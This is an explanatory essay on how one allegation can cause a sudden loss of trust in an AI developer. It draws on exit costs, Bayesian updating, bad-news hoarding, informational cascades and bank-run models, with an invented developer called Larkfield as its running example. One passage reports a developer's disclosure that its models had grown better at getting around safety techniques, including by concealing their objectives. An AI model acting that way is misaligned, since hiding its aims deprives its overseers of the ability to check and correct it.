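# How a single allegation can cause a sudden loss of trust in an AI developer

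## What does it mean for trust in an AI developer to collapse?

AI developers are the companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Nearly everyone who deals with them has to rely heavily on trust. A customer can try a chatbot for an afternoon, but cannot see what the company does with the conversations, what its safety tests found or what its staff argued about before the release. This gives weight to allegations, which are unproven public claims that a developer did wrong or hid a danger. Most allegations have little effect. Occasionally, customers, employees, investors or governments withdraw their support within days of one, and people start to describe this as a collapse of trust.

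*AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) uses "trust collapse" to cover votes against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, security scares at AI companies, a slump in technology shares, and the departure of the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. But a voter who doesn't want a data center nearby may have no view on whether OpenAI is honest. A collapse of trust is easier to define for a single company and the particular people who could stop dealing with it.

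### Who can leave, and what leaving costs

From here on, "exit" means withdrawing from a developer by canceling a contract, resigning, selling shares or refusing to provide new funding.

Consumers have the least at stake and can leave most quickly. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found that about 2.9% of the US consumers whose card payments they studied were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all on plans of $30 a month or less. Cancelling takes a few minutes, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, notes that moving saved conversations, files and workflows to another service takes work. People on free plans, who don't appear in the card records, can just stop using the service.

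Consumers also cancel all the time without any scandal. Egan and colleagues put annual retention at 20% to 45% depending on the provider, so a developer loses more than half of its paying consumers in a normal year. If the cancellations came evenly, that would be roughly 6% to 13% of subscribers every month. CBS News reported that the bank PNC found AI subscriptions "getting stickier," but their average length of seven months still means that roughly one subscriber in seven leaves each month. That is, if anything, slightly faster than Egan and colleagues' estimate, though the rate would be lower if PNC counted subscriptions that are still running. Anyone who wants to show that an allegation drove consumers away has to find cancellations above this background rate and rule out a rival's new model as the cause, because Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases.

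Business customers have more to lose, whether they stay with a developer or leave. They build products on its model and feed it their own customers' data, so a hidden flaw in the model becomes their flaw too, and replacing the model takes work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had swapped the model inside a working system in the past year, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Another 13% said it took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model. These swaps were presumably planned, and a hurried one after a scandal could well go worse.

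Customers' contracts may let them leave an AI developer faster than they can replace the systems they built on its models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Many companies also already use another supplier. Okta, which sells login software, found that most of its enterprise customers were using more than one AI platform in June 2026. Such a company can send new work to its other supplier on the day of the allegation and leave the old system running for months. If customers pay by use, the developer's revenue falls even though nobody has cancelled.

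Employees stake their salary, their professional reputation and usually a large amount of company stock. They can resign at short notice, and good AI researchers find new jobs easily, but leaving typically means giving up unvested shares. Outsiders learn more from a resignation than from a cancelled subscription, because employees have seen the company from the inside.

How quickly investors can leave depends on whether the shares trade publicly. Anthropic's did not until November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files in the US before first selling stock to the public, notes on the cover that there had been no public market for the shares. Holders of private shares have to find a buyer and often need the company's consent to sell. Anthropic (2026) then sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each, and investors can resell such shares on the exchange in seconds. They have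 few other ways to object, since the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors who sell bear the loss from any drop in price so far, but the sale takes no cash out of the developer because somebody else now owns the shares. The developer is harmed later, when it wants to issue new stock or pay its staff in it. Lenders are slower still. Unless the borrower breaks the loan's terms, they usually have to wait until the loan falls due, when they can decline to renew it.

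Governments are also customers that use AI in public services and defense, and a head of government can quickly order agencies to stop using a developer's products. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This followed a dispute over terms of use, in which Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The agencies have to find replacements. Unlike a consumer, a government can also push others to leave by labeling a company a risk or regulating it.

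### Who makes the accusation, and who can check it

| Kind of accusation | What an outsider can check | What usually stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An insider's claim | Whether the person held the job; any documents they publish | What happened inside the company, and whether the insider saw all of it |
| A press investigation | Named sources, published documents, the outlet's past record | Anonymous sources and unpublished files |
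| A victim's report | Often the harm itself; sometimes others can reproduce the failure | Whether the AI system caused the harm, and how often it happens |
| The developer's own disclosure | That the company admits it | What the company left out |
| A government's finding | The published reasoning; a court may review it | Classified or confidential evidence |

These sources overlap, since journalists often relay an insider's account and regulators often start from a victim's. A victim's report is generally the easiest to test, at least when the harm left a trace and the product is on sale to the public. An insider's claim about a concealed test result is about the hardest to test, but insiders may be the only people who know about a hidden danger.

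An entry in a public list of AI incidents does not establish that the developer was at fault. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects reports of specific events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone may submit a report, and the project encourages people to do so even when they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors then process the submissions. The project's lead editor has contributed the most new incidents, 902, followed by anonymous submitters with 156. This is a sensible way to collect failures for researchers to learn from.

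A developer's own disclosure carries weight because the company has little reason to invent bad news about itself, but it can still be incomplete. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, does not vouch for the accuracy or completeness of even a share prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's filing has a notice saying so. Such documents are honest mostly because investors can sue over false statements. An AI developer, unlike other companies, may also not know the full truth about its own models. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure how well the models' aims match what it intends "may decline as a result."

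Government findings often aren't final. After the February dispute, the Department of War (the Pentagon) designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government's actions were retaliation that violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, so the finding is still in dispute. Anthropic says in its filing that the fight could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

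### Opinions, exits and prices

When people say that trust in a company has collapsed, they may mean that opinions changed, that people acted, or that the share price fell. Any of these can happen without the others.

Suppose a former engineer at an invented developer, Larkfield, posts online that the company released a model after it had failed a safety test. A week later, half of Larkfield's customers tell pollsters the company is dishonest, but none of them leave, because they have built their software around the model and suspect that rivals are no better. In this case, only their opinion has changed. In a second case, the customers think the engineer is wrong, but each expects the others to cancel and doesn't want to depend on a supplier that is running out of money. They all cancel, though their opinion of Larkfield's honesty hasn't changed (and if its shares don't trade, there is no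 share price to fall). In a third case, customers and staff are unconcerned, but traders mark the shares down 10% because they expect a fine.

Customers who cancel because they expect others to cancel are in a coordination game, a situation in which each party's best choice depends on how many others make the same choice. Choosing a messaging app is a familiar example, since the best app is the one your friends use. In a coordination game, the same people with the same information about the product can end up all staying or all leaving. A mass exit in which each party leaves partly because it expects others to leave is called a run. The best-known runs are on banks, and economists have formal models of them.

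What people expect of each other depends on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose every Larkfield customer has read the engineer's post privately and assumes that few others saw it. They all know about the allegation, but it is not common knowledge, and a customer who isn't personally worried has no reason to expect many others to leave. Then a newspaper puts the same post on its front page. Nobody learns anything new about the safety test, but each customer now knows that the others have read the post, and that the others know this too, so staying looks riskier than it did the day before.

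Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any allegation, so measuring the effect of one requires a different method, called an event study. The researcher uses some months of ordinary trading to estimate how the share price usually moves with the market, predicts the share's return on the day of the news from the market's move that day, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. If Larkfield's share price usually moves in step with the market and falls 10% on a day when the market falls 4%, the researcher attributes the other 6 percentage points to the news. Economists call this difference the abnormal return.

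Two cases from November 2026 show why subtracting the market's return matters and what its limits are. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that Anthropic's stock ended its first day of trading at just over $97, against an offering price of $83, while US indexes hit seven-month lows. The raw gain doesn't account for the market's poor day, but a proper event study was impossible because the stock had no trading history to compare with. Nvidia, which makes chips rather than models, has a long trading history. Pandey notes that its shares lost nearly 25% of their value in about two weeks after the New York Times first published a report about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. During those weeks, Huang left the company and technology stocks fell. Subtracting the market's return can account for the general fall, but it cannot separate the effect of the article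 from that of the departure, since both are news about Nvidia. Researchers therefore prefer windows of one day or a few days, and still worry about other events within them.

### How vulnerable are developers?

The main reason to think a developer could fail quickly is that it commits to spending long before it has the revenue. Anthropic is the best-documented case because of its filing. Kahn reports that it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in future years, much of it owed regardless of customer demand, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to use. In June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered. A bank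 is fragile because depositors can withdraw today while its loans are repaid over decades. A developer with these contracts has a similar mismatch, because it owes payments for years but could lose much of its income within a month.

The plans also assume growth. Prospective customers who decide not to sign aren't counted as cancellations, but a developer that has bought capacity for them is still left short of money. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

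Secrecy makes an allegation hard to answer. Larkfield could publish its test results, but skeptics would ask what other tests it ran and didn't publish, and few outsiders could rerun the tests on the same version of the model. Meanwhile, consumers at least have alternatives readily available. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, goes a bit too far in describing a market in which people see the chatbots as interchangeable, and Nordqvist cautions that a given customer may need a feature or a privacy arrangement that only one service has.

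An allegation's effect on a developer's income depends on who its customers are. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. An allegation that upsets the general public, such as one about children's safety, therefore threatens OpenAI's income more directly. One that alarms corporate security departments is a greater threat to Anthropic. Companies need weeks to move a working system to another developer, but they can reduce their usage sooner.

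There are also good reasons to expect a developer to survive a bad month or even a bad year. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Kahn's figures put its computing costs in the same period at about $12 billion. At that rate the cash would cover more than five years of computing, though Anthropic's commitments mean that its spending will rise steeply. Demand is also strong, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion exceeding that of the first half. And some of the companies to which Anthropic owes the most, such as Amazon and Google, are also shareholders. If it failed, they would lose their investment as well as the payments, which gives them a reason to renegotiate rather than insist on being paid.

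Developers can also deliberately make it harder for customers to leave. Kahn describes Anthropic offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel and that set a fixed minimum spend. A customer who has signed one will keep paying until the contract ends, whatever it thinks of a new allegation.

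## How can one allegation change so many minds at once?

Customers may leave a developer because they now think worse of it, whatever they expect other customers to do. But a single allegation is usually not much evidence, so it is puzzling that many people change their minds within the same few days. Economists have several explanations, and they disagree about whether trust should return if the allegation turns out to be false.

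### Weighing a claim

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It starts from a prior, which is the probability a person gave the belief before seeing the evidence. Suppose the customers of Larkfield, the invented developer, think there is a 5% chance that it hides serious dangers, and then an engineer publicly accuses it of doing so.

Among 1,000 developers that all look like Larkfield from the outside, a 5% prior means that 50 hide serious dangers and 950 don't. If 40% of the 50 face an accusation like this one and 2% of the 950 face a false one, 20 developers are accused correctly and 19 falsely. A customer who hears the engineer's claim should therefore put the chance that Larkfield is hiding serious dangers at 20 in 39, or about 51%.

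This happens because the claim is 20 times more likely to be made if it is true (40%) than if it is false (2%). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds, here 1 to 19, by the ratio gives odds of 20 to 19, or a probability of 51%. A second independent claim of the same weight raises the odds to 400 to 19, or about 95%. A single claim only 3 times more likely to be made if true would give odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%.

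A second accusation adds almost nothing if it comes from a newspaper repeating the first, or from a colleague who heard the story from the engineer, although readers may mistake it for independent corroboration. Nobody knows how often insiders make such claims falsely, and customers will struggle to estimate it when they can't verify what the insider saw.

A customer leaves when it thinks a hidden danger is likely enough to justify the cost of switching. Suppose that replacing Larkfield's model would cost a company $40,000 of engineering time and that a hidden danger would cost it $100,000. The company should leave once it puts the chance of a hidden danger above 40%, which is its cut-off. Companies of similar size that use the model for similar things face similar costs, so their cut-offs will be close together. If all of Larkfield's customers have cut-offs between 35% and 50%, an accusation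 that raises their estimates to 14% drives none of them away, and one that raises them to 51% drives all of them away, even if no customer considers what the others will do. If the cut-offs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the weak accusation would drive away about 9% of the customers and the strong one about 46%.

When customers have similar cut-offs for leaving, it is also hard to tell which allegation caused them to leave. Suppose they hear three independent claims, each 3 times as likely to be made if true as if false. Their belief rises from 5% to 14%, then 32%, then 59%. They all leave after the third claim, even though it was no stronger evidence than the first two. Different priors spread the departures out. After hearing the engineer's strong claim, a customer who started at 1% ends up at 17%, while one who started at 20% ends up at 83%.

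People don't update this neatly. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) told 500 people about a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with more diamonds than spades. They showed each person a card from one of the decks and asked how likely it was to have come from each. People treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and strong evidence as weaker than it was. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the card was about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from one deck as from the other. The same pattern appeared in basketball fans' predictions of games, sports betting and the prices of stock-market options.

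Both accusations against Larkfield have likelihood ratios well above 1.5, so the average customer would probably react to them less than Bayes' rule implies, while overreacting to gossip that is hardly evidence. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people gave somewhat too little weight to the prior. They tested no prior below 25%, and the mistake could be much bigger with a prior of 5%. A customer who ignored the prior would be 95% sure of Larkfield's guilt after hearing the engineer's claim. It isn't obvious which error would have the larger effect.

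### Bad news that managers have held back

An allegation can also expose problems that have been building up for years. The best-known model of this is by the economists Jin and Myers (2006). Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou (2022) explain in *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk* that managers have reasons to hide bad news from investors who can't see inside the company, a practice economists call bad-news hoarding. But managers can hide only so much, and once the hidden news reaches a tipping point, it all comes out and the share price crashes.

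Suppose Larkfield's shares are worth $100 and its managers can hide up to five pieces of bad news, each of which would take $1 off the price. Over nine months the company has three pieces of good news, worth $1 each, and six pieces of bad news. One piece arrives each month, in the order good, bad, bad, good, bad, bad, good, bad, bad. The true value never moves by more than $1 in a month, and it ends at $97. But the managers publish good news at once and hide the bad, so the share price climbs gradually to $103. They can't hide the sixth piece of bad news, so all six come out and the price drops by $6 in a day. Investors who suspect hoarding will mark the shares down a little in quiet months. But they can't tell a month of hidden trouble from a month in which nothing happened, so the price will still drop suddenly when the truth comes out.

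A whistleblower can end the hoarding early. If the engineer reveals one of the five hidden items in the eighth month, investors learn that silence from Larkfield's managers doesn't mean all is well, and they have to guess how much else is hidden. An item worth only $1 can therefore reasonably cause a much larger fall. The same goes for customers, who may have taken years without reported safety failures as a good sign.

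There is decent evidence that managers hold back bad news. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found that share prices fall further when managers disclose bad news than they rise when managers disclose good news. That fits the idea that managers let bad news build up and then release it all at once, although investors might also just react more strongly to bad news. *Peter DeMarzo* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012), a summary of a study on the timing of company announcements, describes executives who report good news quickly and save bad news for when the media are already full of bad economic news. If AI developers behave like this, an accusation against one of them would give the others a convenient time to disclose their own problems. Outsiders might then mistake a cluster of disclosures for a sudden increase in misconduct.

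It is much less clear that hoarding bad news causes most stock crashes. Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2008), in *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk*, rated companies as more opaque the more they appeared to manage their reported earnings, and found that the stocks of more opaque companies crashed more often. But the link seemed to fade after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened financial reporting.

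Andreou and colleagues are more skeptical, having found no significant link between a company's opacity and a crash in the following year in any period they studied. They count a crash when a stock's weekly return, after removing the movements of the market and the industry, falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average for the year. If returns followed a bell curve, about 5% of companies would have such a week in any given year. The actual figure rose from 5.5% in 1950 to 23% in 2019. In a narrower sample of US companies, it rose from 17% to 27% in the last ten of those years, while opacity fell by about 19%. In *The Nature of Stock Price Crash Risk* (2025), Bhojraj, Dantas and colleagues tested the hoarding theory more strictly, for example by checking whether the same companies also have sudden booms, which would suggest that they are just risky. Opacity was the only measure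 of reporting quality that still fitted the theory.

Experts disagree about how much hoarding explains, and they measure opacity using company accounts. An AI developer could have impeccable accounts while concealing many failed safety tests.

Andreou and colleagues also mention a theory by Hong and Stein (2003) that doesn't assume managers are dishonest. When investors disagree about a company and some of them can't bet against its shares, the pessimists stay out of the market. The price then reflects mostly the optimists' views, and the pessimists' doubts affect it only once it starts to fall. The theory may fit AI developers well, since it is hard to bet against a company whose shares don't trade publicly.

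### Following earlier buyers

Many customers choose a developer partly because others have chosen it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how following others can lead many sensible people to the same conclusion on very little evidence.

In a version of their model, companies decide one after another whether to buy Larkfield's AI model, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each company runs a private trial that gives the right answer three times in four. It can see earlier companies' decisions, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it flips a coin.

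The first company buys if its trial goes well. If it buys, the second company can infer that the first trial went well. If the second company's own trial also goes well, it buys too. If its trial goes badly, the two results cancel out and it flips a coin. If both companies buy, the third knows that the first trial went well and that the second probably did too. This evidence favors buying even if the third company's own trial goes badly, so it buys either way. The fourth company learns nothing from the third's purchase, because the third would have bought whatever its trial showed. The fourth is in the same position as the third, so it also buys, and so does every company after it.

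Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. However accurate the trials are, the chance that a cascade starts within the first ten companies' decisions is above 99.9%. If each trial is right three times in four, the companies have a 19% chance of settling on the wrong choice, although pooling the results of a hundred such trials would almost certainly give the right answer. By the same arithmetic, every company from the third onward thinks there is an 81% chance that the model is good before it looks at its own trial, and this figure stays the same as Larkfield gains more customers.

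This makes a cascade very fragile. Suppose the engineer now makes an allegation that is 2.5 times as likely if the model is bad as if it is good. This is weaker evidence than a failed trial, which is 3 times as likely. Confidence in the model falls only from 81% to 63%. But a company whose own trial goes badly now drops to 36% and declines to buy, so everyone can infer that its trial went badly. If the next company's trial also goes badly, it declines too, and so does every company after it, whatever its own trial shows. The chance that the buyers end up refusing the model is about 69% if it is bad and about 8% if it is good.

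Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal weaker than one person's private information can break a cascade, even if millions of people have joined it. They contrast this with conformity that has other causes, such as needing a product that works with other people's, which gets stronger as more people join. They also note that someone with unusually good information can break a cascade by acting on it. An AI developer's customer with such information might be a bank with its own testing team.

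One of their possible examples is a New Mexico village of 84 corn growers. The share of growers planting a new hybrid seed rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949. The seed yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. They may just have learned this by eating it, in which case the example is weak evidence of a cascade.

AI customers are in a similar position. A company that has used a model for a year knows whether it does the job, so it no longer matters much that others use it. But the company can't learn from using the model whether the developer concealed a failed safety test, so its confidence on that point is more likely to depend on the confidence of others.

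### Checking what nobody had checked

Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, argue that debt works best when people trade it without investigating what backs it. A lender gets back a fixed sum unless things go badly wrong, so it has little to gain from investigating. Bad public news can make investigating worthwhile, and then anyone who trades the debt has to worry that the other side has already investigated and knows something they don't. To avoid this, people trade less than the debt's expected value would justify.

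Suppose a lender is considering an $80 loan against a property that may have a fault that would make it worthless. An inspection costs $2. If the chance of a fault is 1%, an inspection saves the lender 80 cents on average, so it isn't worth doing. If bad news raises the chance to 5%, an inspection saves $4 on average and is worth doing. The lender could instead skip the inspection and lend only $40, since the average loss would then be $2, the same as the cost of inspecting. The loan would halve even though the property's average value had fallen by only about 4%.

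Gorton and Ordoñez (2014) explain in *Collateral Crises* how a long calm can make a later crisis worse. When nobody inspects assets, people gradually lose track of which are good and which are bad. They treat them all as average, so borrowers with bad assets can get loans too. Lending grows, and a shock that makes inspection worthwhile again then does more damage, even if the shock is small.

A company that buys AI services is in some ways like this lender. It pays the same price whether Larkfield's safety work is adequate or excellent, and it loses only if the work is very bad. Say an audit of Larkfield would cost the company $50,000 and a hidden flaw would cost it $2 million. At a 1% chance of a flaw, the audit would prevent $20,000 in losses on average, so the company doesn't order one. At 5%, it would prevent $100,000. An allegation that raises customers' estimates from 1% to 5% leaves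 nearly all of them thinking that Larkfield is probably fine, but it gives them all a reason to start asking questions in the same week. They may then find years-old problems unrelated to the allegation.

Customers who can't check, because so much about a model is secret, can do what the lender did and rely on Larkfield less, for example by sending new work to another supplier. Unlike the lender's inspection, though, an audit of an AI model may not give a clear answer, because even the developer may not fully understand the model.

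### False claims and old news

These four explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an allegation turns out to be false, or when people had already suspected it.

| Explanation | If the allegation proves false | If people already suspected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighing evidence | Opinions go back to where they were, as long as people hear about the correction | Little change, because the suspicion is already in the prior |
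| Hoarded bad news | The price recovers; if the allegation is true, the loss is lasting | A smaller fall, because investors had already marked the shares down |
| Informational cascade | Buyers probably return, but may not | Possibly a large change, if people had private doubts that they never acted on |
| Checking starts | It depends on what the checks turn up | No change until the suspicion is strong enough to make checking worthwhile |

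The cascade is the most difficult case for a developer that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the engineer withdraws the allegation just after two companies' refusals to buy have started a cascade. Later companies will disregard the allegation, but they still know that two trials went badly, so they go back to relying on their own trials. Even if Larkfield's model is good, there is about a 31% chance that buyers will stay away for good.

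Those who leave may also stay away after they change their minds. A customer who spent $40,000 moving to a rival has no reason to spend another $40,000 moving back just because it no longer thinks Larkfield is dishonest. And many allegations are never settled, so Bayes' rule gives no reason to lower the 51% in those cases.

There is a more basic objection. Suppose Larkfield's staff and big investors have known about the subject of an allegation for a year. The staff have already decided whether to stay, and the investors have already adjusted what they will pay for the shares. Why should publishing it in a newspaper change anything?

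An allegation can combine facts that people knew only separately. Five engineers may each know about one failed test without realizing that there were five. An allegation can also draw attention to public information, which people often don't notice. In 1998, shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed rose from about $12 on a Friday to about $52 the following Monday, after a Sunday New York Times article about possible new cancer drugs. The scientific journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the research more than five months earlier. The price stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. The EntreMed news was good, but an old allegation that reaches a front page could cause a similarly sudden fall in trust.

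Neither reply explains how an allegation can change minds when everybody concerned already knows and has noticed the fact it states. Common knowledge explains this case, because a public statement can teach people something even when each of them already knew it was true. Suppose two Larkfield teams have each tested the other's model and found that it failed. Neither team knows how its own model did, and they don't discuss it. Each will withdraw its model on the day it becomes sure that the model failed. An auditor then announces to both that at least one of the models failed, which both teams already knew. Neither team withdraws its model on the first day. But if Team A's model had passed, Team B would have known at once that its own had failed, and would have withdrawn it that day. When Team B doesn't, Team A realizes that its own model must have failed. Team B reasons in the same way,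 and both teams withdraw their models on the second day.

Few real people reason this carefully, so puzzles like this show what is possible more than what usually happens. More commonly, publicity makes people answer for what they know. A corporate buyer who had privately suspected Larkfield for a year could say nothing and renew the contract. Once the story is on the front page, the buyer's boss has read it too and will ask why the company is still a customer. The buyer may cancel without having learned anything new about Larkfield and without caring whether its other customers stay. Customers who do care whether others stay have a further reason to react, and economists' models of bank runs start from that reason.

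## How does the fear that others will leave turn doubt into a run?

A customer that fears being left with a failing supplier has to guess whether other customers will leave, and those customers have to make the same guess. Economists first worked out the consequences of this in the case of banks.

### Two outcomes for the same bank

Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) showed how a healthy bank can fail because it funds long-term loans with deposits that people can withdraw at any time. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100, and the bank puts the $10,000 into a project that will double it in two years. If the bank pulls money out after one year, it gets back only what it put in. It promises $120 to any depositor who withdraws after one year, and splits whatever is left at the end among those who waited.

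Suppose 25 of the depositors need their money early. The bank takes $3,000 out of the project to pay them $120 each, and the other $7,000 grows to $14,000, which is about $187 for each of the 75 who waited. Waiting is the better choice as long as no more than 66 people withdraw early. But if all 100 ask for their money after one year, the bank pays the first 83 in full, gives the 84th $40 and has nothing for the rest. Anyone who expects this rush is better off joining it, even if they don't need the money and have no doubts about the project.

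Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. Diamond and Dybvig conclude that a run needs only a shift in expectations, which "could depend on almost anything." They also show that the bank can't easily remove the danger. If it offered only $100 after one year, nobody would have a reason to run, but nobody would gain much by using the bank either. AI developers face a similar trade-off, because contracts that let customers leave at short notice attract customers but also make a run possible.

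Governments mostly solved this problem for small depositors by insuring their deposits, since an insured depositor has little reason to join a run. Customers of an AI developer have no comparable protection.

The model doesn't determine which of the two outcomes happens, so it can't explain why one allegation starts a run and another doesn't.

### How strong does a developer have to be?

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys a method that Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993 and Morris and Shin applied to currency crises in 1998. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors all know exactly how sound the bank is, and either a run or no run can result. In a global game, each person has a slightly different private estimate. This small change often leaves only one possible outcome.

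The strength of Larkfield, the invented developer, is the largest share of its customers that it can lose and still survive. A customer that leaves gets 0. A customer that stays gains b = 3 if Larkfield survives and loses c = 1 if it fails, in tens of thousands of dollars. If everyone knew that Larkfield's strength was exactly 0.4, there would be two equilibria, as with the bank. In one, all the customers stay and each gains 3. In the other, they all leave and Larkfield fails, so any customer that stayed would have lost 1.

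Now suppose that each customer has its own estimate of Larkfield's strength, which may be up to one percentage point too high or too low. Customers with low estimates leave and those with high estimates stay, so there is a cutoff between them. To find it, consider a customer whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. This customer is undecided and needs to know how many others will leave, that is, how many have lower estimates.

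Say its estimate is 25%. The true figure could be anything from 24% to 26%. If it is 26%, this customer has the lowest estimate and nobody else will leave. If it is 24%, this customer has the highest estimate and everyone else will leave. If it is 25.5%, the estimates range from 24.5% to 26.5%, and a quarter of the customers will leave. Every true figure from 24% to 26% is equally likely, so for this customer, the share leaving is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. Morris and Shin prove that this holds whatever the size and shape of the errors, provided people have only their own estimates to go on.

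The rest is simple arithmetic. Larkfield survives if the share leaving is below its strength. If any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance of that is equal to the strength itself, which we can call s. The undecided customer expects to gain b with probability s and to lose c otherwise, and at the cutoff these balance:

s × b = (1 − s) × c, which gives s = c / (b + c)

With b at 3 and c at 1, the critical strength is 0.25. Larkfield keeps its customers above that level and loses them below it.

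Customers can't settle on a cutoff other than 25%, because some customers near it would do better to switch. Suppose everyone is sure that customers with estimates below 5% will leave, perhaps because a company that weak would fail anyway. A customer with an estimate of 5% then sees at most about a 5% chance that Larkfield survives. Staying is worth at most 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 1, or −0.8, so that customer leaves too. Customers with slightly higher estimates can work this out and also leave, and so on up to 25%, where staying and leaving are worth the same. In the same way, customers who think Larkfield would survive even if everybody left will stay, which leads those with slightly lower estimates to stay, and so on down to 25%.

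Hardly anyone reasons through so many layers, but Morris and Shin point out that a crude rule gives the same answer. A person following it treats every possible share of the others leaving as equally likely, then makes the choice that is best under that assumption.

### Three ways to cross the line

An allegation can cause a run on a developer without weakening it. Suppose Larkfield's strength is 0.4, above the critical strength of 0.25. Then an engineer accuses it of hiding a failed safety test. Customers now expect that if Larkfield fails, those that stayed will have to explain to their own clients and regulators why they ignored a public warning. This raises c from 1 to 3, and the critical strength rises to 3/6, or 0.5. Larkfield's 0.4 is now too low, so the customers leave, although it has the same money and the same model as the day before.

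A small drop in strength can have the same effect. Suppose there is no allegation, c is still 1, and Larkfield's strength slips from 0.27 to 0.24 after it loses a lawsuit. At 0.27, no customer's estimate is below 26%, so nobody leaves. At 0.24, the estimates range from 23% to 25%, and the cutoff is just under 25%. About three-quarters of customers have estimates below the cutoff and leave, but Larkfield could survive losing only 24%. The same drop in strength would have been harmless a year earlier, when Larkfield was stronger, though people would naturally blame the lawsuit.

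A rival can also cause a run. If a competitor offers switching help worth 1 to any customer that leaves Larkfield, staying gains only 2 compared with leaving if Larkfield survives and loses 2 if it fails, so the critical strength is again 0.5. Morris and Shin find a related effect in lending. Collateral reduces each lender's loss if the borrower fails, but it also makes it easier to withdraw, so a borrower with more collateral fails in more cases. Making it safer to stay has the opposite effect. If a cloud company guaranteed to keep hosting Larkfield's model and this cut c to 0.5, the critical strength would fall to about 0.14.

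Runs like these are wasteful. A developer with a strength of 0.24 would have survived if its customers had stayed, and the customers would all have been better off. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, make the same point about Diamond and Dybvig's bank after adding private estimates to the model. The state of the economy then determines whether there is a run, but each depositor still runs only out of fear that others will. This reconciles the view that runs follow real bad news with the view that they are panics. They also found that the more a bank promises to people who withdraw early, the more likely a run becomes.

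Their proof was harder than Morris and Shin's because bank runs don't quite fit the simpler model. The temptation to withdraw is greatest when just enough people are withdrawing to bankrupt the bank. It weakens after that because there is little point in joining the queue once the money is gone.

### Why a public allegation is worse than private doubts

A front-page story, unlike a private doubt, helps each customer predict what the others will do.

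*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) gives the equation for a model with both public and private information, and a numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the public estimate of Larkfield's strength, based on news reports and filings, is typically off by 10 points, and each customer's own estimate by 2. Larkfield's true strength is 0.3, and the public estimate matches it. With b at 3 and c at 1, the critical strength is about 0.17, so Larkfield is safe.

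An allegation then pulls the public estimate down to 15%. Customers give it little weight because they know that their own information is far better, so the typical customer's overall estimate falls only from 30% to a little over 29%. But the critical strength jumps to about 0.52, and almost everyone leaves. A customer whose own estimate is 50% now suspects that it is too high, and so expects most of the others to have lower ones. Those others have also seen the bad news and expect each other to leave.

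Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier, and use it to explain why markets seem to overreact when a central bank announces something traders already knew. They also cite a study by Chwe, who found that advertisers pay a premium for the Super Bowl's huge audience when they sell things people want because others have them, such as the Macintosh computer, but not when they sell things like batteries.

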